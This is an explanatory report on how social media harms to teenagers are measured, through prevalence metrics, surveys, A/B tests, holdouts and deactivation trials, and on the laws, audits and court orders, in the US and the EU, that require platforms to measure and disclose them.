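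Even so, both figures can be correct. If 1,000 teenagers each view 2,000 posts and comments a week, they have two million views in all. If bullies target 110 of those teenagers and each victim sees about 15 cruel items, bullying accounts for 1,650 views, or 0.08% of the total. If the app then shows everyone twice as many harmless posts and comments, prevalence falls by about half, but the number of victims is still 110.

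The two figures also use different definitions. A caption that everyone at one school recognizes as an attack on a particular girl may look harmless to a rater. Companies have acknowledged that "borderline" posts, which almost break a rule, often attract more engagement, so software that ranks by engagement may promote them. A company can also lower its prevalence figure by narrowing its rules. In drug-trial terms, prevalence is a surrogate endpoint, and outsiders have no good evidence of how well it predicts the number of people harmed.

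Instagram asked a random sample of its users directly about their experiences in a survey called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). Among those aged 13 to 15, 21% reported that within a single week they had seen content that made them feel worse about themselves, 19% had received unwanted sexually explicit content, and 13% had received an unwanted sexual advance. In the same week, 8% had seen content that showed or encouraged self-harm, and 4% had been offered drugs.

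Surveys also have faults. People disagree about what counts as bullying, and they misremember when things happened. Survey answers also change less than prevalence does when engineers make a small change, so surveys make poor weekly targets for product teams. Lubin and colleagues want companies to collect both survey answers and prevalence figures, so that outsiders can see how much of what users describe falls outside a company's definitions.

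### Facebook's tests on reshared posts

Unlike a survey or a prevalence metric, an A/B test can show what caused the bullying, because it assigns users to each version at random. Lubin and Iyer report that one of the Facebook changes to reshared posts described earlier cut some misinformation by 7 to 12% by replacing a part of the ranking software called "downstream value". That part gave a post credit for the activity it would probably generate if people reshared it. The company therefore knew that this part of its ranking formula was spreading falsehoods.

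A later experiment with the same kind of change had less favorable results. In the fall of 2020 Facebook, working with outside academics, removed every reshared post from the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers for three months. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that the volunteers saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They also knew less about current events afterwards, and their political opinions did not measurably change. A study that measured only misinformation or only news knowledge would have missed either the harm or the benefit.

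A/B tests also go wrong because users affect one another. Suppose a platform tests a prompt that asks teenagers to reconsider a cruel message. Every 100 teenagers send 30 cruel messages a week without the prompt and 20 with it. Half the teenagers get the prompt, and their messages go equally to friends in both groups. For every 200 teenagers, 50 cruel messages go out each week, and each group receives 25. Comparing the number of cruel messages received would show no difference between the groups, although giving everyone the prompt would cut cruel messages by a third.

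Tests of limits on reshares have a similar problem. If a company limits reshares for 1% of users, people who write inflammatory posts still get attention from the other 99%, so they have no reason to write differently. Tests can also overstate a feature's benefits. A feature that helps some users' posts may do so by taking attention from everyone else's, and that gain will disappear once everyone has it.

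### Keeping some users on an old version

Tests on platforms usually last weeks at most, and thousands of changes overlap. The standard remedy is to withhold changes from a holdout group of users for longer. In 2022, Meta's analysts described a test in which some Facebook users received only the few notifications they were most likely to want. Visits to the app fell at first, but after about a year the loss had become a gain, and the users were more satisfied. A two-week test would have led the company to resume sending the extra notifications.

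Lubin and colleagues propose a "universal" holdout, a group of users who would get no product updates for six or twelve months, to match companies' planning cycles. Companies could exempt changes that would be unethical to withhold, such as protection against a new scam. The plan also pairs the holdout with outside surveys. Suppose 20% of teenagers both inside and outside the holdout report a bad experience at the start of the year, and by the end the figure is 22% inside and 25% outside. Something other than the product, perhaps a bad news year, probably accounts for two points of the five-point rise outside the holdout, and the company's updates account for the other three.

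Users in a holdout group, who stay on the old version, still read posts written by people on the new one, so they are never fully insulated from its effects. Some may notice that they lack a feature their friends have and leave, which makes those who stay harder to compare with everyone else.

### Paying people to quit

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), published in a journal in November, reports the largest experiment in which people left a platform. Before the 2020 presidential election, the researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all American adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app and would leave it for $25 a week. They offered $150 to a randomly chosen 27% to stay away for six weeks, and gave the rest $25 to stay away for the first week only. Because everyone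 knew the study was about quitting, it was harder for either group to guess which answers the researchers expected.

After the election, participants rated how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Allcott and colleagues combined the answers into one index and measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely answers vary. The long break improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. By comparison, the average psychological intervention in a 2021 meta-analysis improved mood by 0.27 standard deviations.

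The Instagram result is fragile. Taken alone, it had a 1.6% chance of arising by luck if quitting did nothing. But the experiment had 61 main and secondary outcomes, most of them political, and correcting for this raised the figure to 14%, well above the 5% limit the researchers had set in advance. The most quoted number, an improvement of 0.111 for women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram (Business Today, 2026), comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned. This finding is a good reason to run another trial on young women.

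People who left Instagram moved all the time they saved to other apps, and those who left Facebook gained only about nine minutes a day offline, according to Northeastern University. So the trial compared Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and web browsing, and didn't measure the effect of giving up all of them. Some participants answered the final survey up to two weeks after getting their accounts back, which probably shrank the measured effect a little.

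Reason (2025) counted eight Meta researchers among the working paper's 27 authors. The academics were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

Meta had more control over Project Mercury, a study it ran with the survey firm Nielsen. According to court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025, people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves with others less. Meta ended the project without publishing the results. Internally, it attributed them to negative media coverage of Facebook, which might have led participants to expect to feel better. A Meta spokesman later said the method was flawed.

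The objection is reasonable in principle, because people know when they have quit Facebook and no placebo exists. But every such study has this flaw, including those whose results a company likes. Some of Meta's own staff disagreed with the decision, and one compared it to tobacco companies keeping quiet about cigarettes. Without a published paper, other researchers can't check how large the effects were or whether Meta's criticism was fair, much as doctors couldn't check the unpublished antidepressant trials.

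Smaller experiments on cutting back, rather than quitting, have produced mixed results. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments with more than 870 young adults, who were asked to limit themselves to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Their mental health did not improve, but most of them broke the limit, so the experiments tested the effect of being asked to cut back more than the effect of using less social media. *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that heavy users who already have symptoms of depression or anxiety may benefit from cutting back. CSMaP, a research center at New York University, is running a two-week trial in 23 countries, with more than 8,000 participants planned.

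### How many people a study needs

Detecting small effects requires very large studies. Under the usual threshold for statistical significance, when there is no real effect, there is a 5% chance of finding a significant difference by luck, 2.5% in each direction. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at that threshold, the number of people needed in each group is about 15.7 divided by the square of the effect in standard deviations.

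| Effect, in standard deviations | People needed in each group | Roughly comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 | An average psychological intervention |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | Quitting Facebook or Instagram for several weeks |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | What a single feature might do |

On a five-step scale with a standard deviation of about one step, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations is equivalent to one person in 20 moving by one step, say from "often" depressed to "sometimes". A study needs 25 times as many people to detect an effect a fifth as large.

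Academics can afford a study of the size in the first row. For example, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), which paid people to stop using AI assistants, recruited 625 people to detect an effect of 0.3. The second row requires a project the size of the one Allcott and colleagues ran, and even their Instagram experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 or more. Its estimate of 0.041 is therefore imprecise, and the true value could plausibly be between 0.01 and 0.07.

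Only a platform can run a trial as large as the one in the third row, and even that is harder than it looks, because software logs clicks automatically but measuring mood requires a survey. If 2% of users answer an in-app question, the company has to ask nearly eight million people in each group, and those who answer may not resemble those who don't. This makes a finding of no effect hard to interpret. In 2020 Instagram employees told Mark Zuckerberg that hiding the number of likes on posts had not changed overall measures of well-being, according to documents published by the *Wall Street Journal*. That could mean likes are harmless, or that too few people answered to detect an effect.

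A shift as small as 0.05 standard deviations can affect many people. Suppose 15% of teenagers are depressed and a platform lowers every teenager's mood by that amount. The share who are depressed would rise to about 16.2%, or 120,000 more teenagers out of every ten million.

An average effect of 0.05 standard deviations could also come from a platform that has no effect on 19 teenagers in 20 and harms the other by a full standard deviation. Among those harmed, the depression rate would rise from 15% to almost 50%. To tell these two cases apart, researchers have to look at heavy users separately. A random sample of 6,300 contains only 63 people from the top 1% of users, and comparing two groups of that size can reveal only effects of about half a standard deviation or more. Lubin and colleagues therefore want studies to include extra people from the top 1% and even the top 0.1%, whom a platform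 can identify exactly.

### When everyone else stays online

Some researchers think that experiments on individuals, however large, measure the wrong effect. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that people who blame social media for the decline in teenagers' mental health are making a claim about the effect of a whole generation joining, while the experiments measure the effect of one person, usually an adult, leaving for a few weeks after years of use.

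The effects of one person quitting social media for a few weeks can differ a lot from the effects of a whole peer group quitting for longer. A girl who has spent two years comparing herself with influencers may not lose the habit in three weeks. If she quits alone, she misses out because her friends still organize their lives on the app, and she may still hear what people posted about her. But the benefits of quitting could also fade as the novelty wears off, so a short trial might overstate them.

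Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else kept it, and the average was $59. But the students would have paid an average of $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to give it up together, which suggests that many of them used the app mainly because others did.

One study has examined the effect of a whole community joining at once. Facebook reached American colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005, and Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students' mental health at colleges with and without it during that period. Mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations where Facebook had arrived, which is somewhat larger than the effect of quitting in the 2020 experiment. Facebook had no news feed during the college rollout.

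Felton recommends trials that assign whole groups, such as schools, so that friends quit together. They are expensive because students at one school resemble each other, which means a trial needs more of them. If only 2% of the variation in mood lies between schools, a trial with 200 schools of 1,000 students each is about as informative as one with 9,500 unrelated students. In Bradford, England, a team led by Amy Orben and Dan Lewer is running a trial with about 4,000 pupils in which entire year groups cut back at the same time.

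Felton argues that small effects in individual trials don't count against the theory that social media caused the decline. If that is right, the theory's supporters need to say what result would. A reasonable answer would be a group trial that also found small effects.

### Asking teenagers directly

Jonathan Haidt and Jeff Hancock disagree about how much social media contributes to the teen mental health crisis, but both want an independent survey that asks American teenagers what harmful things happened to them on each platform. In *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?* (Haidt, Hancock and Lim, 2026), Haidt, a psychologist, calls social media one of two leading drivers of the crisis. Hancock, of Stanford, thinks it is one of many factors and has benefits too. Their model for the survey is Instagram's BEEF survey, which the public learned about only in 2023,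 from the whistleblower Arturo Béjar. Their other model is car safety, where researchers who collected crash data showed that some injuries came from the design of the car, such as a steering column that drove into the driver's chest.

The first results appeared in *JAMA Pediatrics* in September 2026. An earlier version, *Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026), covers 482 teenagers aged 13 to 17 from a panel meant to represent the whole country. During 2025, they reported what had happened to them in the previous four weeks, both in person and on 20 platforms, including email and text messages.

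| Experience in the past four weeks | Online | In person |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted sexual images | 13.5% | 2.0% |
| Violent images | 10.5% | 1.6% |
| Content encouraging self-harm | 9.6% | 5.1% |

*Risks faced by teens online vary by platform, study shows* (Medzerian, 2026) reports that more teenagers said they were bullied in person than on any single platform. Unwanted contact and sexual advances were most common on Snapchat, while Instagram tended to have more disturbing content. About 43% of TikTok users blamed the app for disrupted sleep, compared with 28% of Instagram users and 11% of people who text. Girls were almost twice as likely as boys to feel worse about themselves because of what others posted or sent. Parental controls made no significant difference to exposure, though the sample was small and could easily have missed a modest effect.

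The comparison with email and texting is the best part of the design because it shows that teenagers don't blame every screen. But the gaps between platforms don't prove that one app is more dangerous than another. TikTok may attract teenagers who already stay up late, and people who spend three hours a day on an app have more chances of a bad experience than people who spend ten minutes.

The sample is also too small for Haidt and Hancock's purpose. To detect a fall from 10% to 8% in the share of a platform's users who receive sexual advances, the survey would need about 3,200 of that platform's users each year. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 1,458 teenagers but asked about only three platforms. Ravi Iyer, a co-author, also testified as an expert witness in a recent trial of Meta. His years at the company gave him relevant experience, but a permanent survey would be more persuasive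 if nobody with a stake in the lawsuits ran it.

### How large the harm is

*Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray et al., 2026) combined studies that followed children over time. Across the 153 studies, social media use was associated with more depression, self-injurious thoughts and substance use, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.21, according to HealthDay (2026). Correlations of this size mean that social media use accounts for under 1% to about 4% of the differences between young people in these outcomes.

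Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, is a prominent critic of the view that social media caused the decline in teenagers' mental health. In a 2024 review of Haidt's book in *Nature*, she argued that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and mostly found no effects, small ones or mixed ones. Where a link does appear, she thinks it often runs the other way, because teenagers who are already struggling use social media more or differently. In a recent talk quoted in Masnick's *Kids and social media*, she noted that teen violence, drinking and pregnancy have fallen to historic lows. She also worries that bans will harm young people and draw attention from other causes of their distress.

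Her point about the direction of the link is strong, and it is why correlations can't settle the argument. Allcott and colleagues compared the usual methods without random assignment to their own experiment and found that the results differed in unpredictable directions. The link may also run both ways. *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike* (Dolan, 2026) describes a five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents. The study suggests that compulsive use and depression worsen each other in mid-adolescence, especially in girls, but it found no such cycle for anxiety. The fall in violence and drinking is weaker evidence, because a generation can drink less and still be more depressed.

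Other skeptics go further. The psychologist Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn't Improve Mental Health*, calls the predictive value of time on social media "basically zero" once researchers control for personality, family and school. Those controls may remove part of the effect, since a platform could harm a teenager partly by making school life worse. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) cites two large studies as evidence against the alarm. One followed about 25,000 English pupils and found no sign that heavier use led to more symptoms a year later. The other, of about 100,000 Australian children, found that moderate users had the best well-being, while heavy users and non-users had worse. Tech Policy Press describes a Dutch team that questioned 479 teenagers daily for 100 days and found that effects differed between platforms, which would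 help explain why studies of "social media" as a whole disagree.

Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch reply in the World Happiness Report (2026) with several lines of evidence, including experiments and company documents, some much stronger than others. A shorter version, After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media*, cites Meta research in which large majorities of clinicians believed that social media worsens teenagers' anxiety and depression. Clinicians mostly see teenagers who are unwell, and their impressions are the kind of evidence that Congress refused to accept for drugs in 1962.

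Their definition of safety supports their case better. They call a product safe if ordinary use neither substantially raises the risk of mental illness nor regularly exposes young users to serious direct harm. Odgers and Ferguson mainly dispute the first condition. A stranger's sexual advance to a 13-year-old is a harm whether or not she later becomes depressed, and a survey of a few thousand teenagers can measure how common such advances are, without needing 157,000 people in each group.

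## Proposals and laws that require measurement and outside review of platforms

Outside researchers can survey teenagers without a platform's permission, but they need the company's help to see the results of its A/B tests, keep some of its users on an old version, or identify its heaviest users. Platforms have mostly helped when it suited them, and several proposals and laws would require them to. These schemes differ in who measures, who reviews the results, who pays, what the public can read, and what happens after a bad result.

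### When access was voluntary

In April 2018, Facebook agreed to share data with academics through a new body called Social Science One, led by Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford. Weeks earlier, the public had learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Charitable foundations paid for the research and academics selected the projects, so Facebook could not choose the researchers.

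But Facebook still had to hand over the data, and it spent almost two years working out how to do so without exposing individual users. In 2019 the foundations threatened to pull out. In February 2020 researchers got a table of about 38 million web links that people had shared, with random noise added to protect privacy. The following year an Italian researcher, Fabio Giglietto, noticed that the numbers did not match a report Facebook had published. The company had left out about half of its American users because it could not estimate their political leanings. Facebook apologized, but researchers had already spent more than a year working with the faulty table.

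Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University tried to study Facebook's political ads without the company's help. Their project, the NYU Ad Observatory, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that they stop, and in August 2021 it shut down their accounts, saying a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) privacy order required it to do so. An FTC official replied publicly that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research. McCoy later testified as an expert witness in a case against Meta about how the company's staff had described autoplay and endless scrolling, according to the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court.

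Companies do have reason to worry about privacy, since an academic's app collected the Cambridge Analytica data. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports an October 2026 ruling in a separate New Mexico case over what Meta told the public about its data practices, including after that scandal. A company facing penalties of that size will be cautious about sharing users' records, but it can also cite privacy to refuse researchers it dislikes. Outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart when the company makes the decision.

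This history fits the three lessons that Morten, Nicholas and Viljoen drew from drug-trial data: sharing has to be compulsory, data about individuals needs stricter rules than aggregate data, and an independent body has to run the system. Social Science One had independent academics and funding, but nobody outside Facebook could check the data or compel the company to supply it on time.

### A plan written for a judge

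The most detailed American scheme grew out of two papers published in the summer of 2023. In *Accountability Infrastructure*, Lubin and Gilbert (2023) argued that removing bad posts addresses "acute" harms, in which one person injures another, but not "structural" harms that build up through long exposure, such as damage to mental health or social trust. They wanted product teams to test every change against measures of health as well as growth, and to follow a "do no harm" rule on the health measures. A company could otherwise pursue profit freely until the evidence showed that a population's health had meaningfully suffered. Under drug law, by contrast, a company must show a benefit before it can sell its product.

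They also argued that regulators need a way to observe a harm before anyone can fully explain its cause. A month later, Lubin's paper with Iyer proposed a narrower legal duty based on this idea, which would require a company to keep records of its experiments and open them to approved reviewers.

By 2025 Congress still had not passed such a law, but more than 40 state attorneys general had sued social media companies. So Lubin and colleagues wrote a plan that a judge could adopt after a verdict or a settlement. In a settlement, a company can agree to terms that a court might strike down if a legislature imposed them. In 1998, for example, the tobacco companies accepted marketing limits similar to some that courts had already rejected.

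Under the plan, the judge appoints a group of outside researchers from several fields and sets aside part of the money from the case to pay them for several years. One precedent is the technical committee that monitored Microsoft after its 2002 antitrust settlement.

The company keeps the universal holdout group described earlier. It gives the researchers a running inventory of its experiments and their results, along with the goals it set for its product teams. It also adds measures of harm to those experiments, such as users' reports of harassment or lost sleep.

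Suppose Instagram tests a new way of suggesting accounts to follow. The inventory might show that the new version raised follows by 2% and reports of unwanted sexual advances by 4%, and that the team's target for the quarter was follows. Outsiders wouldn't learn this from the launch announcement. Reviewers would look at the company's decisions together to see whether it keeps choosing growth, but the plan doesn't require the company to abandon every change with a bad side effect.

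Meanwhile, the researchers ask users of that platform and its rivals the same survey questions the company asks. If the company's survey found that 8% of young teenagers had been bullied in the past week and the outside survey found 14%, the researchers would know to check how the company draws its sample. The outside survey also covers long-term outcomes such as depression, which the company's short experiments are likely to miss. The researchers would also try to give the public a live ranking of the posts with the most engagement.

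The researchers would normally see totals, not private messages or individual histories. They could inspect individual records on the company's own computers to confirm that the totals were accurate. They would report regularly to the court and publish only totals.

The plan gives much less detail on what should follow a bad result. The judge would get the report and decide what to do, with no agreed level of bullying or sleep loss that counts as failure. A drug company agrees on its endpoint with the FDA before the trial starts, partly to avoid a later argument about what the result means. A court using this plan would benefit from setting a few thresholds at the start.

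Lubin and colleagues acknowledge other risks. Critics say the tobacco settlement did too little to reduce smoking, and some blame a settlement with opioid distributors for making it harder to get medicines that treat opioid addiction. The parties negotiate settlements among themselves, with less input from the public and experts than a law would get. Users would also not consent individually to the court's experiments, though they don't do so for the tests platforms already run either. Three of the ten co-writers had worked as consulting experts for an attorney general suing a social media company, and one of them, Zachary Ward, testified for the state in New Mexico.

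His evidence there also shows another difficulty, the small size of a single state. In March 2024 about 195,000 people aged 13 to 17 used Instagram in New Mexico. If Meta kept half of them on an old version and surveyed both halves, a 2% response rate would yield only about 2,000 replies from each. A survey that size could detect a rise in unwanted sexual advances from 13% to a little over 16%, but would probably miss a rise to 14%. A holdout group has to cover much of the country to be useful, and a state judge has no power to order that.

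### Bills in Congress

The *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, which Senator Chris Coons and colleagues from both parties have promoted since December 2021, is the closest thing in Congress to a law on researcher access. Under the 2023 version, university and nonprofit researchers would propose studies to the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds much academic science. If the foundation approved a study, a platform with at least 50 million monthly American users would have to supply the data under privacy rules written by the FTC. The FTC could treat a refusal as it treats a company's deception of its customers. The bill would also protect researchers who collect public material with tools such as browser extensions, a protection that would have covered the NYU project.

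The foundation, rather than the platform, would decide which researchers get access. But nobody outside the platform would see the results of a particular experiment unless a researcher thought to ask for them. Neither chamber had voted on the bill by the end of 2025.

The Senate passed the *Kids Online Safety Act* in July 2024 by 91 votes to 3, as part of a larger package, but the House did not take it up. Its sponsors, Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, reintroduced it in May 2025. Public debate has mostly been about its "duty of care", which would require platforms to take reasonable care in product design to prevent harms such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation of minors. Its audit clause has had less attention. It would require platforms with more than 10 million monthly American users to publish an annual report, based on an independent third-party audit, on the foreseeable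 risks to minors and what the platforms had done about them.

The platform would hire the auditor. The clause does not require the platform to run any experiment or survey, so an auditor could write a competent report on the company's policies without learning whether they worked. The consequences of an unfavorable report depend on the duty of care, because the FTC could use the report as evidence that a platform had violated that duty. A House version introduced in December 2025 left the duty out, so an unfavorable report under that version would mainly embarrass the platform.

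Senator Michael Bennet's *Digital Platform Commission Act*, introduced in 2022 and again in 2023, would create a new regulator, for which he cited the FDA as a precedent. Five Senate-confirmed commissioners would write rules for digital platforms, investigate them and fine them. The largest platforms would face extra duties, which could include algorithm audits and regular public risk assessments. The bill leaves nearly all the details to the commission, which would let it adjust its rules as products change, as the FDA did when it spelled out what counted as a well-controlled trial seven years after Congress had asked for one. The lack of detail also makes the bill hard to judge, since a future commission might demand very little.

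Bennet's commission would not approve products before release. A 2023 bill from Senators Lindsey Graham and Elizabeth Warren came closer to such approval. It would require the dominant platforms to hold a federal license, which the regulator could revoke after repeated serious misconduct, but the license would cover the company rather than each feature. Congress acted on neither proposal.

### Minnesota and California

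Minnesota passed a law in 2024 that requires social media platforms to disclose their A/B tests. Since July 2025, platforms have had to post an explanation of any product experiment on 1,000 or more users, including the versions compared. They must also post the experiment's effects on how much people saw or engaged with content that users rate as high or low quality, that goes against users' stated preferences, or that breaks the platform's rules. The law also covers how platforms rank content and how heavily people use them. The state attorney general enforces it.

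The law costs the state little because the platform does the measuring and posting. But it provides no reviewer, so nobody checks whether the posted list is complete, and a company could hide one troubling experiment among thousands of routine ones. The required outcomes also don't include sleep, victims' reports of bullying, or depression, so an experiment could worsen a teenager's mood without affecting anything the company has to post.

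California legislators proposed a state e-safety commission. Its name is similar to that of Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who can order platforms to explain how they protect users. In 2023 the commissioner fined X, formerly Twitter, A$610,500 for failing to properly answer questions about child abuse material. Without a similar power to order answers, a Californian commission would have to rely on what platforms chose to tell it.

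| Scheme | Who measures | Who reviews | Who pays | What is published | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (bill) | Researchers, using platform data | The National Science Foundation approves studies | Researchers' grants, with platforms supplying the data | The researchers' findings | Nothing automatic |
| Kids Online Safety Act (Senate bill) | The platform | An auditor the platform hires | The platform | A yearly report | The FTC may sue over the duty of care |
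| Digital Platform Commission Act (bill) | The platform, under the commission's rules | The commission or auditors | The federal budget, with audit costs left to the rules | Whatever the rules require | Fines or new rules |
| Minnesota's 2024 law (in force) | The platform | Nobody in particular | The platform | Experiments on 1,000 or more users | Nothing automatic |

### Audits in force in Europe

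The European Union's *Digital Services Act* has required outside audits since 2023. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each year these companies must assess the "systemic" risks of their services, including risks to minors, public health, elections and users' mental well-being. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks.

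It must also do an assessment before releasing any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. This rule falls between premarket approval and required measurement after launch, because the company must look for harm before release but doesn't need anyone's approval.

TikTok broke the rule in April 2024, when it launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app gave users points for watching and liking videos, which they could exchange for vouchers. The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, said TikTok had not assessed the risks beforehand, particularly of addiction among children, and threatened to suspend the scheme. TikTok suspended it within days, and in August made a binding promise not to bring it back in the EU. Under American law, no official would have had grounds to ask for the assessment. Under a drug-style rule, TikTok could not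 have launched the app until an official approved it, so no child would have collected points while the Commission was deciding what to do.

Each year the company pays an outside firm to check whether it has met its duties. The firm may not have sold the company consulting on the same subjects in the previous year, audit it for more than ten years running, or take a fee that depends on the result. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the company has a month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. The company must publish the audit and the risk assessment within about three months, with confidential passages removed.

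The first audit reports came out in late 2024. EY audited Facebook and Instagram, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Most of the overall opinions were negative, but a company gets a negative overall opinion if it fails a single duty. A platform that forgot one item in its advertising archive would get the same grade as one that ignored risks to children. The conclusions on individual duties are much more informative, and on many of them the auditors were satisfied.

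Auditors generally checked whether a company had a process for assessing risks and had followed it, but they had no agreed standard for judging whether the assessment was right. On some duties that the Commission was already investigating, they declined to reach a conclusion. The risk assessments mostly described policies and safety tools and gave few of the numbers needed to judge whether the tools worked, whereas a drug application includes trial results. A coalition of civil-society groups complained in 2025 that the reports concentrated on what users post and neglected how the product's design contributes to harm.

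A platform that pays its own auditor can shop for a lenient one, just as a device maker can when it chooses its private reviewer. The negative opinions suggest that the audit firms were at least willing to find fault. But they may have found it easier to be strict about small, clear rules, where a finding has little effect on the client, than about whether a recommendation system harms teenagers.

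So far, enforcement has relied little on the audits. The Commission opened cases against X, TikTok and Meta before any of them had an audit report. In December 2025, two years after opening its case against X, it issued its first fine, of €120 million. The fine was for keeping researchers from public data and for breaches involving X's paid "verified" check marks and its advertising archive. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide revenue, which for Meta would be about $12 billion, based on its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. In October 2025 the Commission also reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's endless scroll, autoplay and notifications broke the Act because TikTok had not properly assessed how addictive they were.

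In that last case, the Commission used the duty to assess risks to challenge the product's design. But the Commission took about two years after opening the case to reach a preliminary finding, and TikTok could keep the features in the meantime.

The Commission charges platforms a yearly fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide profit to cover the cost of supervising them. A company with a $10 billion profit would owe at most $5 million, and one that lost money would owe nothing. The fee resembles the FDA's user fees, but platforms don't get faster decisions in return, so they have had less reason to support it. Meta and TikTok challenged the way the Commission calculated the fee, and in September 2025 an EU court ruled for them on procedural grounds.

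Researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, which is the route X obstructed. Since October 2025 they can also apply for nonpublic data through the national regulator in the country where the platform is based, usually Ireland. They must show that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data safe, and are studying a systemic risk. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data. The platform can ask for changes on grounds of security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides. The detailed rules list A/B test results among the data researchers might request.

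This goes further than anything in American law, and it follows all three lessons from drug-trial data. Lubin and colleagues, writing before it took effect, hoped it would supply both evidence and experienced partners for American courts. Researchers must still guess which experiments to ask platforms for, because no public register lists them. Drug companies in the United States have to register their trials, so doctors can look up even those that ended badly.

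### What juries and judges have ordered

On 25 March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their products as a child. Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reported an award of $3 million that day, and punitive damages brought the total to $6 million. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). The sum is small for either company, but many similar suits were pending. The verdict did not require anyone to measure anything, because the jury was deciding what had happened to one person and had no reason to set up a survey.

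The day before, a jury in Santa Fe had ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $375 million for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms. The jury counted 75,000 violations at $5,000 each. Internal documents greatly helped the state prove its case, and they included measurements by Meta that became public only because of the lawsuit. In June 2019, for example, a company test of inappropriate contact with children on Instagram found that 26% of the accounts the software recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. In August 2022, another document reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use.

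Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, and ruled on 6 August that Meta had created a public nuisance. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million into a fund for five years of services, with $420 million for treatment and only $9 million for running and evaluating the programs. He also ordered changes to Facebook and Instagram for New Mexico users under 18, including a limit of 90 hours a month, hidden like counts, and no notifications at night or during school.

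The state had also asked for a child safety monitor. A Meta compliance executive had testified that a monitor would slow down new safety features (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Safety Monitor Would Create Roadblock, Judge Told*). Biedscheid refused the request for a different reason. He had compared Meta to a factory whose harm to children was its pollution, and he said a monitor would normally measure the pollution and report whether it was within limits, but the state wanted one who would also choose the pollutants and decide how much of each was acceptable.

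His objection is fair, but a more specific request could have met it. The state could have asked for a yearly survey of 13- to 15-year-olds, using the questions from Instagram's own BEEF survey, and named the level of unwanted sexual advances that would count as failure. A monitor would then have had something definite to measure. Biedscheid said he might appoint one later for a particular term that kept causing disputes.

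The order requires Meta to report publicly to the court on its own compliance twice a year, and the state may ask any agency or outside expert to review the reports. Most of the terms, such as hiding like counts, can be checked by looking at the app. The only numerical target for an outcome concerns Meta's rate of detecting new images of child sexual abuse, which the company must report and improve by at least 5% within five years. Outsiders cannot easily verify this rate, because calculating it requires an estimate of how many images Meta missed. The order also leaves it unclear whether a current rate of 60%, for example, would have to rise to 63% or 65%.

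The judge went further on researcher access, ordering Meta to keep open its Content Library, a database of public posts, and a data-sharing partnership with the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit. University oversight boards, not Meta, will decide which researchers are qualified and which studies to approve. This removes the veto that Facebook used against the NYU team. But Meta still chooses what goes into the library, and the order does not address the results of Meta's experiments. University boards are used to judging whether a study is ethical, but may be uneasy about judging whether it is worthwhile.

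One set of terms works like the approval of a drug label. The state must approve the safety notices that Meta shows New Mexico users before they appear. For five years, Meta also needs the consent of the state or the court to weaken any of the required protections, but it can strengthen them at any time. Drug rules likewise make it easier to strengthen a safety warning than to weaken one.

Biedscheid did not order changes to the ranking algorithm, endless scrolling or autoplay. He thought such an order would probably conflict with free-speech law and with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. He also thought it unfair to burden Meta but not its competitors. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reported that Meta would appeal. The five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

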